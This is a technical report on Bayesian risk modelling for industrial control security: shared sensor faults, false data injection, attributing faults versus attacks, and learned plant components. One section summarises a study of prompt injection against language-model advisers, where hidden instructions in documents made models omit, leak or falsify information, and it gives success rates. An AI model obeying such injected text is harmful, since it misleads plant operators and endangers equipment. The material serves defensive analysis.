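If the tank's two detectors make mistakes independently, the probability of compromise is 45% when both raise an alarm. Suppose instead that both receive their data through one gateway, a device that passes messages between the sensors and the rest of the network, and that nine in ten false alarms come from a gateway fault that corrupts the data and trips both detectors at once.

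Each detector still gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, so a test of either one alone would show nothing unusual. The gateway is at fault in 0.9% of hours. In the other 99.1%, each detector gives a false alarm of its own about 0.1% of the time. The probability of two alarms in a normal hour is therefore

0.009 + 0.991 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0090

In a compromised hour, the probability that both detectors raise an alarm is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as before. The probability in an uncompromised hour is 0.0090, so the likelihood ratio is 0.81 / 0.0090 = 90, compared with 8,100 for independent detectors. The posterior odds of compromise are 90 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.9%.

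One alarm also gave 0.9%, so the second alarm added no information. When the first detector alarms in a normal hour, the second also alarms 90% of the time, because the gateway has usually triggered both. The second detector is just as likely to alarm in a compromised hour.

Even a small amount of sharing weakens the evidence.

| Share of false alarms caused by the gateway | Probability of compromise after two alarms |
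|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 7% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.9% |

The owner can look for a shared fault by counting how often the detectors alarm together during normal operation. Independent detectors would alarm together about once in 10,000 hours, or every 14 months. If the gateway caused nine in ten false alarms, joint alarms would come about every five days, and a month of records would reveal the problem. If it caused only 1 in 100, the fault would be much harder to find, because joint alarms would come about every seven months.

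Faults also persist, which creates the same dependence over time. The dynamic Bayesian network reached 45% after three consecutive alarms from a single detector, but it treated false alarms in different hours as independent. A gateway fault lasting three hours would produce the same three alarms.

### Adding sensor health to the network

To represent a shared fault in the Bayesian network, the analyst adds a node for the gateway's condition and draws arrows from it to both alarms. Each alarm's probability table then depends on the gateway as well as the controller.

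| Gateway | Controller | Chance that each detector alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Normal | 0.1% |
| Working | Compromised | 90% |
| Faulty | Either | 100% |

The gateway starts with a 0.9% probability of being faulty. When both alarms sound, the network calculates a 99.1% probability that the gateway is faulty and a 0.9% probability that the controller is compromised.

The new node also helps analysts decide what to check next. If a technician tests the gateway and finds a fault, the fault fully explains the alarms, and the probability of compromise falls back to 0.01%. If the gateway is working, the likelihood ratio of the two alarms becomes (0.9 / 0.001)² = 810,000, and the probability of compromise rises to 98.8%. Adding a third detector behind the same gateway could not change the estimate that much.

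The 98.8% figure holds only if the remaining false alarms have no other shared cause. If a second hidden fault tripped both detectors only once in 100,000 hours, about once in 11 years, the figure would drop to 88%. An extreme probability calculated from a few alarms depends on events so rare that plant staff may never have seen one.

The same idea applies to the level sensor. Its reading has two causes, the true level and the sensor's health, and the health variable might have four states:

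- Working: the reading is close to the true level.
- Drifting: the reading has an error that grows over time.
- Silent: no reading arrives.
- Falsified: an attacker chooses the reading, so it says little about the true level.

In a dynamic network, the sensor's health each hour also depends on its health an hour earlier, so several bad readings from one fault no longer count as independent evidence. It depends on the controller's state too, because an intruder in the controller may be able to falsify readings. If falsification becomes probable, the network gives the reading less weight, and the range of possible free volumes widens.

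Maintenance records can supply the probabilities that a sensor drifts or goes silent, but the analyst again has to rely on judgement for the probability of falsification. Findrik (2017) proposed a related tool for nuclear control systems, an evidential network, for drawing conclusions from unreliable sources of information. With such a network, the analyst can leave part of the belief unassigned instead of dividing it all between "compromised" and "not compromised".

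### False readings that agree with each other

A plant can test readings against one another using a physical model. Electricity grids do this routinely. A control centre collects measurements from meters across the grid and estimates the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each junction. In the simplified linear version, called the DC model, the measurements z and the state x satisfy

z = Hx + e

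where H describes how each meter responds to the state and e is the meters' random error. The program finds the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best, then calculates the total mismatch ‖z − Hx̂‖. A mismatch above a set threshold means that some of the data are bad.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that this test can miss false readings. The test measures whether the readings agree with one another under the model. False readings that describe another possible state of the grid can agree as well as the true ones did, so the mismatch stays just as small and no threshold would separate the two. Similarly, if the plant checks the tank's two level measurements by subtracting one from the other, a false change of the same size in both leaves the difference at zero.

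Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of standard grids. In the largest, with 1,122 meters, falsifying ten was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one part of the estimated state. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. The attacker also needs access to the meters or their data, and many meters are in protected substations. The DC model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. The result shows that data can pass the test and still be false, but not that such attacks are easy.

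Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, examined the opposite question of when a defender can recover the true state despite false readings. They describe the plant by two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds e(t) to the readings y(t). This term is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any size for a corrupted one. The defender knows A and C but not which sensors are corrupted.

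The defender can't recover the plant's true state when two different states could both explain the readings. Suppose two states would produce different readings on only four sensors. If two of the four match one state and two match the other, the defender can't tell which pair is false. Recovery from q corrupted sensors is therefore guaranteed only if any two states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation. No plant can meet this condition if half or more of its sensors are corrupted.

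With two sensors, the defender can see that they disagree but can't tell which is wrong. Three sensors allow recovery from one corrupted sensor, and five allow recovery from two. The tank's two level measurements are therefore enough to raise an alarm but not to determine the correct level.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this maximum, meaning that a system whose A and C were drawn at random would reach it with probability one. Real plants are not random, however. Most of their sensors respond to only a few parts of the process, so protection depends on how many sensors would respond to a particular error. This explains how ten false meters out of 1,122 can defeat a grid's check even though ten is far below half. If a change of state appears on only ten meters, a defender working from a single set of readings can correct at most four corrupted ones, however many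 other meters the grid has.

The result also assumes a linear plant with an exactly known model, no measurement noise, and a set of corrupted sensors that stays the same during the observation. Checking how many corrupted sensors a particular plant can tolerate may require testing every subset of sensors, and 50 sensors have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method of recovering the state, but it can't always tolerate as many corrupted sensors as the slower one.

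Their main result also assumes that the defender knows the commands reaching the equipment. The tank's attacker controls the pump, so this assumption may not hold there. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives the conditions for recovering the system's state when both sensors and actuators may be corrupted, provided that the defender can set an upper limit on how many of each are corrupted.

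Counting sensors also misses faults they share. Suppose 15 sensors send their data through three gateways, five through each. An attacker who takes over just two gateways controls the data from ten sensors, well over half. For a plant like this, the useful limit is one compromised gateway out of three.

### Attack or failure?

Once the staff know that a reading is wrong, they have to work out why. Replacing the sensor won't remove an intruder from the network, but treating every worn sensor as an attack soon exhausts the security team. A wrong diagnosis can be dangerous in a nuclear plant, where operators have set procedures for equipment failures. Smidts and colleagues warn that an attack disguised as a failure could lead operators to carry out a procedure that makes matters worse.

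Researchers in the Netherlands built a Bayesian network to help floodgate operators judge whether a faulty water-level sensor was attacked or failed by accident. Operators use it after they notice that the sensor is wrong, for instance because its reading differs from a physical scale. The central node represents the cause, either intentional attack or accidental failure. Eight factors above it make one or the other more probable, such as easy access to the sensor or poor maintenance. The nodes below it represent test results, such as whether cleaning the sensor fixes the problem.

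Water authorities would not release records of attacks or failures, so the researchers relied on experts. Five took part in a workshop and nine answered a questionnaire on which factors and tests to include. Ten people from the Dutch water sector then supplied the probabilities, which the researchers averaged with equal weights. The central table would have needed 256 numbers, but the researchers cut this to nine by assuming that the factors act independently.

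Five experts reviewed the structure of the network and asked for no changes. Nobody tested the probabilities against real events, because no floodgate or suitable testbed was available. The researchers showed only that the network gives sensible answers in two invented cases. In one, cleaning fixed the sensor, and the network rated a failure as more likely than an attack. In the other, easy access and a redundant sensor with the same wrong reading pointed to an attack. The matching readings are uncertain evidence of an attack, because a fault in a shared gateway could also make both sensors wrong.

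The Ohio State group extended a classifier that uses both physical measurements and network traffic, which Smidts and colleagues had built for a reactor's feedwater system. To test the method on equipment, Vaddi, Pietrykowski and colleagues, in *Dynamic bayesian networks based abnormal event classifier for nuclear power plants*, connected two water tanks and a controller to a nuclear plant simulator and staged 27 attacks and 14 failures. They used eight of these events to tune the probability tables. The classifier correctly labelled the other 33 and located the cause in 32 of them.

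The classifier's perfect score on 33 events is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. This is still stronger evidence than there is for the floodgate network, because the classifier was tested on events that its builders hadn't used for tuning. But its data came through separate equipment that attackers could not reach, so the test didn't cover corrupted inputs.

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) included corrupted inputs, though only in a simulation. The simulation modelled four oil wells with 15 instruments and three gateways, where heat and dust could also disturb the readings. A physics-based digital twin calculated the expected values, and a machine-learning classifier used the differences between these and the measured values to estimate a probability for each possible cause.

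| Cause | Median time to alarm | Correct label at the alarm | Correct label six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Heat or dust | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

Attacks set off the alarm fastest but were the hardest to recognise, because the early evidence looked like a fault. Some cases stay ambiguous however long the staff wait. A slow drift in one sensor can come from wear or from an attacker, and Aljumaily and colleagues deliberately made the two almost identical in the simulation. The readings are then about equally likely under either cause (a likelihood ratio near 1), so the probability of an attack depends mainly on how common attacks and faults are.

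They also compared ways of acting on the probabilities, using invented costs in which a missed attack cost ten times as much as a needless call to the security team. Following the most probable label cost about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack. Waiting six hours and sending doubtful cases to an analyst cost least, but the calculation included no cost for waiting. Acting at once is better if each hour of an attack costs more than about 0.4–0.8% of the loss from missing it. The tank can overflow in 1.5 hours, so its owner could not wait that long and should make the process safe before finding the cause.

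An attacker who understood the twin's physical model did much better. The simulation raised an alarm in 45% of these attacks but labelled only 2% as attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues say their simulated attacker was imperfect.

Physical data alone may therefore not show whether a fault or an attack caused a false reading. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from the software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. Its method starts from the measurement named in an incident report, then traces backwards through the program to find where the value came from and forwards to find which commands it affected. It then compares the recorded events along that path with patterns typical of faults and attacks. A false reading that entered through an unexpected network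 message leaves a different trail from one that a damaged panel produced. The paper tests the method on five cases, including one designed to make it give the wrong answer. The method still needs an analyst and investigates a failure after the event, so it could update a live estimate only with a delay.

### What better measurements cost

A plant can make its readings harder to falsify or easier to check. Each remedy leaves some problems untouched.

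| Remedy | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement path | A fault or false reading on one path | False readings on both paths |
| Physical consistency check | Readings that break a physical law | False readings that obey the law |
| Signed data | Messages that somebody forged or changed on the way | A worn sensor, or a sensor that the attacker controls |
| Local gauge | A false level on the operator's screen | Anything that happens between visits |

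An independent path needs its own sensor, cable, gateway and power supply. If the tank's second detector had all of these, two alarms would again justify the 45% estimate. A soft sensor is cheaper, but it makes errors of its own and is not independent if its inputs pass through the same gateway. Vaddi and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether their separate monitoring system would be practical in a real plant and how much it would cost.

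A physical consistency check needs little extra hardware if the instruments are already installed. For the tank, the change in volume must equal inflow minus outflow. If nothing flows out, but the inflow meter shows 20 cubic metres an hour and the level reading stays constant, at least one instrument is wrong.

The check also protects digital twins. A twin that constantly corrects itself using sensor readings can absorb a false signal and then agree with it. *BALLAST* (2026) runs a learned twin next to a separate mass-balance check. The monitor treats the sensor data as manipulated if the twin and the sensors agree but the balance fails, and treats the twin as wrong if they disagree but the balance holds. Over 100 trials, this defence cut the success rate of data-poisoning attacks on the twin from about 79% to 12%. It does not cover an attacker who understands the balance and falsifies readings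 and command logs together, the weakness Liu and colleagues found in grids.

These models need clean data and regular refitting. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) fitted one twin to seven days of attack-free operation at SWaT and another to 14 days at WADI, a water distribution testbed. The owner of a working plant can't be sure that its data is free of attacks, as researchers at a testbed can. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved their oilfield model to a new simulated site without refitting it, the model labelled every alarm an attack. Refitting the physical twin restored the model's accuracy but used 60 three-day records of normal operation, or 180 days of data.

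Signing lets a receiver verify that a message came from a particular device and that nobody changed it on the way. Older industrial protocols lack this check, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades, according to CISA. The agency published guidance on the subject on 10 February 2026, MeriTalk reported. CISA interviewed plant owners and operators to find out why so few use the secure versions, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026).

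Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the reasons given for not adopting secure protocols, which were mostly about cost and reliability. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes with a licence fee on top. Some protection messages in electrical substations have to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that slow devices could not sign them in time. Signing also depends on digital certificates that expire, and an expired certificate could cause a device to reject a critical safety message. A plant can keep its old devices and secure their traffic with a gateway, but the traffic between the devices and the gateway stays unprotected.

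CISA advises owners to sign messages broadly and encrypt only where secrecy matters. Many operators had assumed they had to encrypt everything, which would make their own monitoring harder. For the tank, signing would make the "falsified" state less probable if the attacker had access only to the network. Signing would not help if the attacker controlled the device that signs the readings, or if a sensor drifted, because the wrong values would still carry valid signatures.

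A local gauge, such as a glass tube on the side of the tank, shows the level without a computer, so nobody can change it from the network. It is cheap to install, but somebody has to read it in person. If a worker visits every eight hours and an attack can start at any time, the chance that a visit falls within the 1.5 hours before an overflow is 19%. With hourly visits, at least one would always fall within that period, but many water tanks are at unstaffed sites.

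## What does machine learning inside the plant change?

Any of the tank's soft sensor, its two anomaly detectors and the pump's controller may be a learned model. A learned model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules an engineer can read, so its builder can know how well it performed on past records but not what it will do in new conditions. It can therefore fail in ways that ordinary software does not, and an attacker has more ways to make it fail.

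### What a learned component adds

When a tank drains through an opening in its base, the outflow rises with the square root of the water level. Suppose the outflow in cubic metres per hour is ten times the square root of the level in metres. A soft sensor has to estimate the level from the outflow. Its builder has records only of levels between one and two metres, and fits a straight line that is exact at both ends of that range.

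| True level | Outflow (cubic metres per hour) | Soft sensor's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10.0 | 1.00 metres | none |
| 1.5 metres | 12.2 | 1.54 metres | 4 centimetres too high |
| 2 metres | 14.1 | 2.00 metres | none |
| 3 metres | 17.3 | 2.77 metres | 23 centimetres too low |
| 4 metres | 20.0 | 3.41 metres | 59 centimetres too low |

Within the range of the records, the estimate is off by at most about 4 centimetres, so a test on more records from that range would find no problem. The error is largest when the tank is fullest, which is when a low reading does the most damage. A more flexible model would not solve this, because the records don't cover those levels.

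Plants often operate outside the range of their recorded data. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, list the usual causes as instrument drift, changes in raw materials, equipment servicing and new control policies. Collecting new samples, analysing them in a laboratory and retraining the model can take hours or days. During that time, the model's biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

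Large neural networks are harder to inspect than a straight-line model because nobody can easily tell why they produced a particular output. CISA and its partner agencies warn that this makes errors harder to diagnose and lengthens recovery. They consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

An attacker could always falsify a controller's readings or replace its program. With a learned component, the attacker can also alter the records it learns from, perhaps months earlier and in a database outside the control network. Attackers can also use model updates. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes models with hidden faults that appear only under particular conditions, so ordinary acceptance tests can miss them. Language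 models add a further weakness because they receive both instructions and information as text, so a sentence in a document can act as a command.

### A soft sensor with a failing input

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, measured how well soft sensors perform when one of their instruments fails. They trained six types of model on nine datasets. One dataset came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, where the models inferred the concentration of one chemical from 33 other variables. They then corrupted one input at a time in ten ways, such as a constant offset, a growing drift or a stuck value, at 20 levels of severity. They compared each model with a naive baseline that always predicts the average value from the training data.

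The table shows the results for the chemical plant. The last column gives the lowest severity at which a fault on one input made the model no better than the naive guess.

| Model | Rise in error, averaged over all faults | Severity at which the worst fault matched the naive guess |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.7% | 25% of maximum |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.7% | 30% |
| PatchTSMixer (neural network) | 0.6% | 30% |
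| xLSTM-Mixer (neural network) | 0.7% | 30% |
| TST (neural network) | 1.0% | 50% |
| ModernTCN (neural network) | 5.9% | 5% |

All six models look reliable on average, but each has at least one input whose failure can make the model useless. (Low severity doesn't always mean a small disturbance, since a sensor stuck at its average value counts as mild on this scale.) The average is a fair guide to equipment faults, which are more or less random, but an attacker who understands the model would choose the worst input.

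Results on one dataset did not carry over to another. On battery data, faults at least doubled every model's average error. ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data across the nine datasets, but faults raised its error to about 2.1 times its clean-data level, compared with 1.3 times for XGBoost. Brandt and colleagues also trained one neural network in three ways meant to make it withstand faults. All three reduced the accuracy lost to faults but made the network less accurate on clean data.

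To mislead a soft sensor, an attacker needs to reach one of its instruments, the link that carries the readings, or the records that staff use for retraining. Laboratory samples, a local gauge and a safety trip with its own level switch still protect the plant. Staff can also remove the bad input. When Brandt and colleagues replaced a faulty input with its training average, a model trained with some inputs missing lost only about 3% of its accuracy. Their experiment assumed that the faulty input was already known. It also corrupted only one input at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker takes over a gateway that carries several.

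### A learned controller

A learned controller acts directly on the equipment, as the agents at the Fadhili gas plant do. The owner must decide whether a controller that performed well in simulation is safe to install. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval test for this decision and tries it on two simulated plants, a paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process.

They exposed controllers to noisy readings, delays, drift and other disturbances, and scored each run on how often the controller broke the process limits, how bad the worst cases were and how fast it recovered. A controller counted as unsafe if its score was too low in more than 5% of the conditions that the plant expected to face. The approval test works in four steps:

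1. It simulates the controller mainly in conditions near the point where it begins to fail.
2. A second model uses the results to calculate a risk score p between 0 and 1.
3. The test adds a safety margin q. The team set q using 500 other controllers whose true safety they had measured, so that the score understated the risk by more than q for at most about 10% of them.
4. If p + q is at most 0.05, the plant installs the controller. If p alone is above 0.05, the plant rejects it. In all other cases the test abstains and the plant keeps its conventional controller.

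| Controller | Installed controllers that proved unsafe |
|---|---|
| Learned, with no approval test | 29.4% |
| PID, the standard industrial control formula | 22.3% |
| Learned, with the best rival approval test | 8.6% |
| Learned, with the new test | 4.4% |
| Same, when conditions differ by 10% from those assumed | 7.2% |
| Same, when conditions differ by 30% | 19.4% |
| Same, at 30%, with regular recalibration | 9.2% |

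The conventional PID controller also struggled with noise and delay in these trials. The test cut the share of unsafe learned controllers to about a seventh, but most of that benefit disappeared when conditions differed from those assumed. Its mathematical guarantee, that at most 10% of controllers are both approved and unsafe, holds only for the conditions the owner specified and for controllers similar to the 500. Attackers have no reason to stay within those conditions. The results also depend on how well the simulators match real plants.

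An attacker can also act before anyone builds the controller. Some engineers now design controllers directly from stored measurements, without first modelling the plant mathematically. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that falsified records can make any controller designed this way destabilise the real plant. The attacker must be able to read and rewrite the stored data, but doesn't need to know the plant's equations or the design method, or touch the running equipment. The proof covers linear plants in which sensors measure every relevant quantity, and the team confirmed it only in simulations. They note that building a model first gives engineers a natural chance to notice that the data look wrong, which the direct method skips. A trial in a simulator should also reveal the instability,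 unless engineers built the simulator from the same falsified records.

Once the controller is running, the plant can limit the commands it may give and keep a conventional controller ready. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for local electricity grids that estimates its own uncertainty and hands over to a conventional optimiser when the estimate passes a threshold. The paper sets the threshold from past critical states, so that the optimiser would have taken over in a chosen share of them. This protects against unfamiliar conditions but not necessarily against an attacker, because false readings copied from a normal day look familiar and may leave the uncertainty estimate low. The safety trip still protects the plant then, provided that it takes no data from the controller.

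### A language-model adviser

A language model that answers operators' questions can give wrong answers even when no one has attacked it. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents in industrial work, classes two such errors as hallucinations: giving a result for a sensor that doesn't exist, and identifying a temperature of 32°C but then reporting 52°C. An operator would have trouble spotting the second error because 52°C may be a normal reading.

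In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested how language models respond to malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. They gave five models six industrial tasks, such as writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. In 3,000 trials, they placed a malicious instruction either inside a source document or at the end of the request, telling the model, for example, to leave out information, reveal something confidential or replace a true fact with a false one. A program then searched the output for signs that the model had complied.

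The attack succeeded in 65.1% of trials, with a rate of 57% when the instruction was inside a document and 73% when it was in the request. The choice of model mattered most, with success rates ranging from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Instructions to falsify a fact worked best, succeeding in 97% of the maintenance trials. Even the Claude model accepted 45% of falsifications, although it almost always refused the other kinds of instruction. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like an ordinary request, since users often tell a model that some detail is out of date.

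The documents were synthetic, and four of the five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. But many plants don't allow their data to leave the site, so they have to run models on their own hardware, which favours small models. The three small open models in the experiment all had success rates above 83%.

An attacker may therefore need no access to the control network. The attack can come through a manual, a supplier's data sheet or a maintenance note that the adviser reads. Advisers that use outside software tools can also be attacked through those tools. Hatami and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an update made one such tool secretly copy every email it processed to an attacker.

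A false answer from an AI adviser can affect the equipment only if the adviser can send commands or a person acts on the answer. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an adviser that GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants to help engineers trace which conditions in the control program could have caused a shutdown. The adviser can only read data, and its language model runs on site.

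The adviser uses fixed software to build a map of the control program from the official export file and to answer eight types of question by searching the map. The language model may help interpret the question and then explains the results, but it can't change the retrieved evidence that the engineer sees. The adviser declines questions outside the eight types. If a name could refer to several components, it asks which one the engineer means.

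Fu and Gabriel reached this design after two prototypes that relied more on AI. In the first, an AI model read a 6,979-page printout of the control program, and only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. The second let a language model plan its own searches. On 40 test questions, fixed search plans used a twentieth as much text processing as the model's plans and retrieved the same results on every run. A hidden instruction in a manual cannot alter the map, but the explanation can still contain mistakes, and the design depends on the export file being genuine.

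### Adding the component to the risk model

An analyst can represent a learned component in the tank's Bayesian network with a variable W, "output wrong". For the soft sensor, W might mean that the estimate is off by more than half a metre. W depends on whether the component's input is normal, shifted (outside the range of the training data) or manipulated. The figures below are illustrative, except the chance of manipulation, which is the tank's usual 1 in 10,000.

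| State of the input | Probability of the state | Probability that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.99% | 1% |
| Shifted | 5% | 20% |
| Manipulated | 0.01% | 90% |

The total probability of a wrong output is

P(W) = 0.9499 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.0196

or about 2%. Suppose that a worker reads the local gauge and finds that the soft sensor is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives a 51% probability that the input has shifted and a 0.46% probability of manipulation. The error makes an attack 46 times more likely than before, but a shift is still over a hundred times more likely than an attack.

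These probabilities should change with events in the plant. If technicians have just serviced the equipment, the analyst might raise the probability of shifted input to 50%. Wrong outputs then become much more common, at 10.5%, so each one is weaker evidence of an attack, and the probability of manipulation after a wrong output falls to 0.09%. An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule could exploit this by attacking soon after servicing.

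The analyst can estimate the first row from records that the builder kept out of training, and the second from records after earlier changes in the plant. Where such records are scarce, experiments help. Jang and colleagues measured how quickly approved controllers became unsafe as conditions shifted, although their figures are shares of controllers, not hours. For manipulated input, the analyst should use a component's worst-case behaviour, because an average over random faults is appropriate only if the attacker chooses at random. The figure also has to be specific to the model in use, since it would range from about 11% to 90% across the language models that Watson and colleagues tested.

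### When a detector drifts

Anomaly detectors are often learned components too, and their error rates affect how strongly each alarm indicates compromise. Suppose the plant changes its pumping schedule, and one of the tank's detectors then gives false alarms in 5% of normal hours instead of 1%. Its likelihood ratio falls from 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 to 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. After one alarm, the odds of compromise are 18 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.18%.

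| Evidence | Estimate at the old false-alarm rate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.9% | 0.18% |
| Alarms from both detectors, if both have drifted and are independent | 45% | 3% |

A risk model that still uses the old false-alarm rate overstates the probability fivefold after one alarm and about fifteenfold after two. Operators also have to deal with roughly one alarm every 20 hours instead of one every four days. An hour without an alarm provides almost the same evidence as before, because the detector is still quiet in 95% of normal hours.

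The plant can notice the drift by counting alarms. In a 168-hour week, a healthy detector gives about 1.7 false alarms and the drifted one about 8.4. A healthy detector would give eight or more alarms in only about one week in 3,000. CISA and its partners recommend a related check, comparing an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

Correcting the false-alarm rate automatically creates a new weakness. If the risk model recalculates the rate from recent weeks, an attacker who can trigger harmless alarms for a month can raise it. An alarm during the real attack then has a likelihood ratio of 18 instead of 90, so the model gives it less weight. A person should therefore look for the cause of the extra alarms before anyone changes the rate.

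### One data source for three components

The plant's controller, anomaly detectors and risk model may all use the same data, so one error can mislead all three without an attack. In the draining tank, the soft sensor reads 3.41 metres when the level is 4 metres. If the controller uses that figure, it keeps pumping. An anomaly detector that learned from the same records raises no alarm, because outflow and estimated level still follow the usual straight-line relationship. The risk model subtracts 3.41 metres from the tank's height and overestimates the free space.

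Here a shared source hides a real danger, whereas the shared gateway made two detectors raise false alarms together. The analyst can add a node for the source, as with the gateway, and draw arrows from it to the controller's input, the detector and the estimated free volume. Evidence about that node has to come from something that doesn't depend on the source, such as the local gauge.

Shared training data cause the same problem more slowly. If staff retrain the detector every month on recent readings, a gradual fault or a patient attacker can shift what it classifies as normal operation a little each time.

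A check that doesn't use the learned model avoids some of this. In *BALLAST*, the learned digital twin needs retraining when the equipment's behaviour has drifted by more than about 15%, which might take two to four days. The separate mass-balance check doesn't use the twin, so an outdated twin doesn't affect it. But the check assumes that the pumps work at their nominal rates, so real wear could mislead it too. The experiment didn't test this because it changed only the twin, not the simulated plant.

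### What the official guidance offers a modeller

The December 2025 guidance by CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners has four principles for plant owners: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It also lists ten risks, and an analyst can try to place each one in the tank's model.

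| Risk in the guidance | Possible place in a risk model |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Probability that somebody manipulates the input or the model |
| Data quality | Error rate on normal input |
| Model drift | Probability of shifted input, and the error rate under it |
| Lack of explainability | Time needed to find and correct a fault |
| Operator workload and unnecessary downtime | False-alarm rate and the operator's response time |
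| Regulatory compliance | Outside the model |
| Dependency on AI | Chance that an operator notices a danger that the AI missed |
| Interoperability | Chance of missing or garbled readings |
| Complexity | Extra components and connections in the graph |
| Reliability | Chance of a wrong or invented output |

Some of the recommendations would also produce data for a risk model. The agencies advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, record the AI's actions under its own identity, and set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation. They prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system doesn't become a permanent route into it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. A modeller can treat that as a reason to leave out any arrow from a language model to the safety trip, and to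 check that the plant has no such connection.

The CSIRO review by Thapa and colleagues, from August 2026, deals only with large general-purpose AI such as language models and agents, so it says little about soft sensors. It sorts the risks into five "risk dynamics":

- Capability emergence: AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities.
- Infiltration pathways: attackers enter through data, models and suppliers.
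- Cross-system propagation: a failure spreads from one system to others.
- Control authority: people lose effective control over what the system does.
- Response capacity: the organisation may lack the skills and procedures to detect, contain and recover from a failure.

Propagation is the most useful of these to a modeller, because plants may share a supplier. Suppose 20 water works each use an AI model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a compromised update in a year. The expected number of affected plants is 0.02 a year whether the models are separate or identical. If the models are separate, the chance that all 20 plants are hit in one year is practically zero. If they all receive the same update, it is 1 in 1,000. The shared update leaves the average loss unchanged but gives Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve a much longer tail, which an assessment of one plant at a time would not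 show.

Thapa and colleagues also propose judging a defence by the time from the start of an incident to its containment, rather than by the detector's accuracy or speed alone. In the tank example, the tank overflows after 1.5 hours, so a detector that needs an hour is too slow if staff then take another hour to confirm the alarm. They add that a signature on a model shows where it came from but not that it behaves safely.

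Neither document gives probabilities, although the agencies define AI risk as a measure of probability. Thapa and colleagues count how many of their sources discuss each dynamic, from 157 for capability emergence (new attacker capabilities) to 23 for propagation (failures that spread between systems), and warn that these counts are not incident frequencies. A modeller who used them as weights would make capability emergence look almost seven times as important as propagation. Researchers may have written less about propagation mainly because it is hard to observe.

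## What can operators add?

Operators have three roles in a live risk model. They supply evidence that doesn't pass through the plant's network, they influence whether the tank overflows by how quickly they respond, and they act on the model's estimate. These roles can interfere with each other. For example, an operator who trusts the estimate completely stops looking for evidence that could correct it.

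### Operator reports as evidence

After independent alarms from both of the tank's detectors, the probability that the controller is compromised is 45%, or odds of 0.81 to 1. Suppose the operator then walks to the tank and compares the local gauge with the level on the screen. The two agree 95% of the time in normal cases, with exceptions caused by drift or misreading, and 20% of the time in compromised cases, because some attackers don't alter the level reading.

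| Gauge and screen | Normal | Compromised | Likelihood ratio | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 95% | 20% | 0.21 | 15% |
| Disagree | 5% | 80% | 16 | 93% |

Agreement does not mean the system is safe, since 15% is still about 1,500 times the starting probability. The gauge is most useful when other evidence is inconclusive. If the operator found the same disagreement when the estimate was still 1 in 10,000, the probability would rise only to 0.16%.

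Operators also sometimes skip the walk and write "agrees" anyway. If they do this one time in ten, a report of agreement lowers the estimate only to 19%. A report of disagreement still raises it to 93%, because operators who skip the walk never report disagreement.

The program should ask for the reading rather than the operator's opinion. An operator who has seen both alarms may report a probable attack because of them, and a program that treated that report as new evidence would count the alarms twice.

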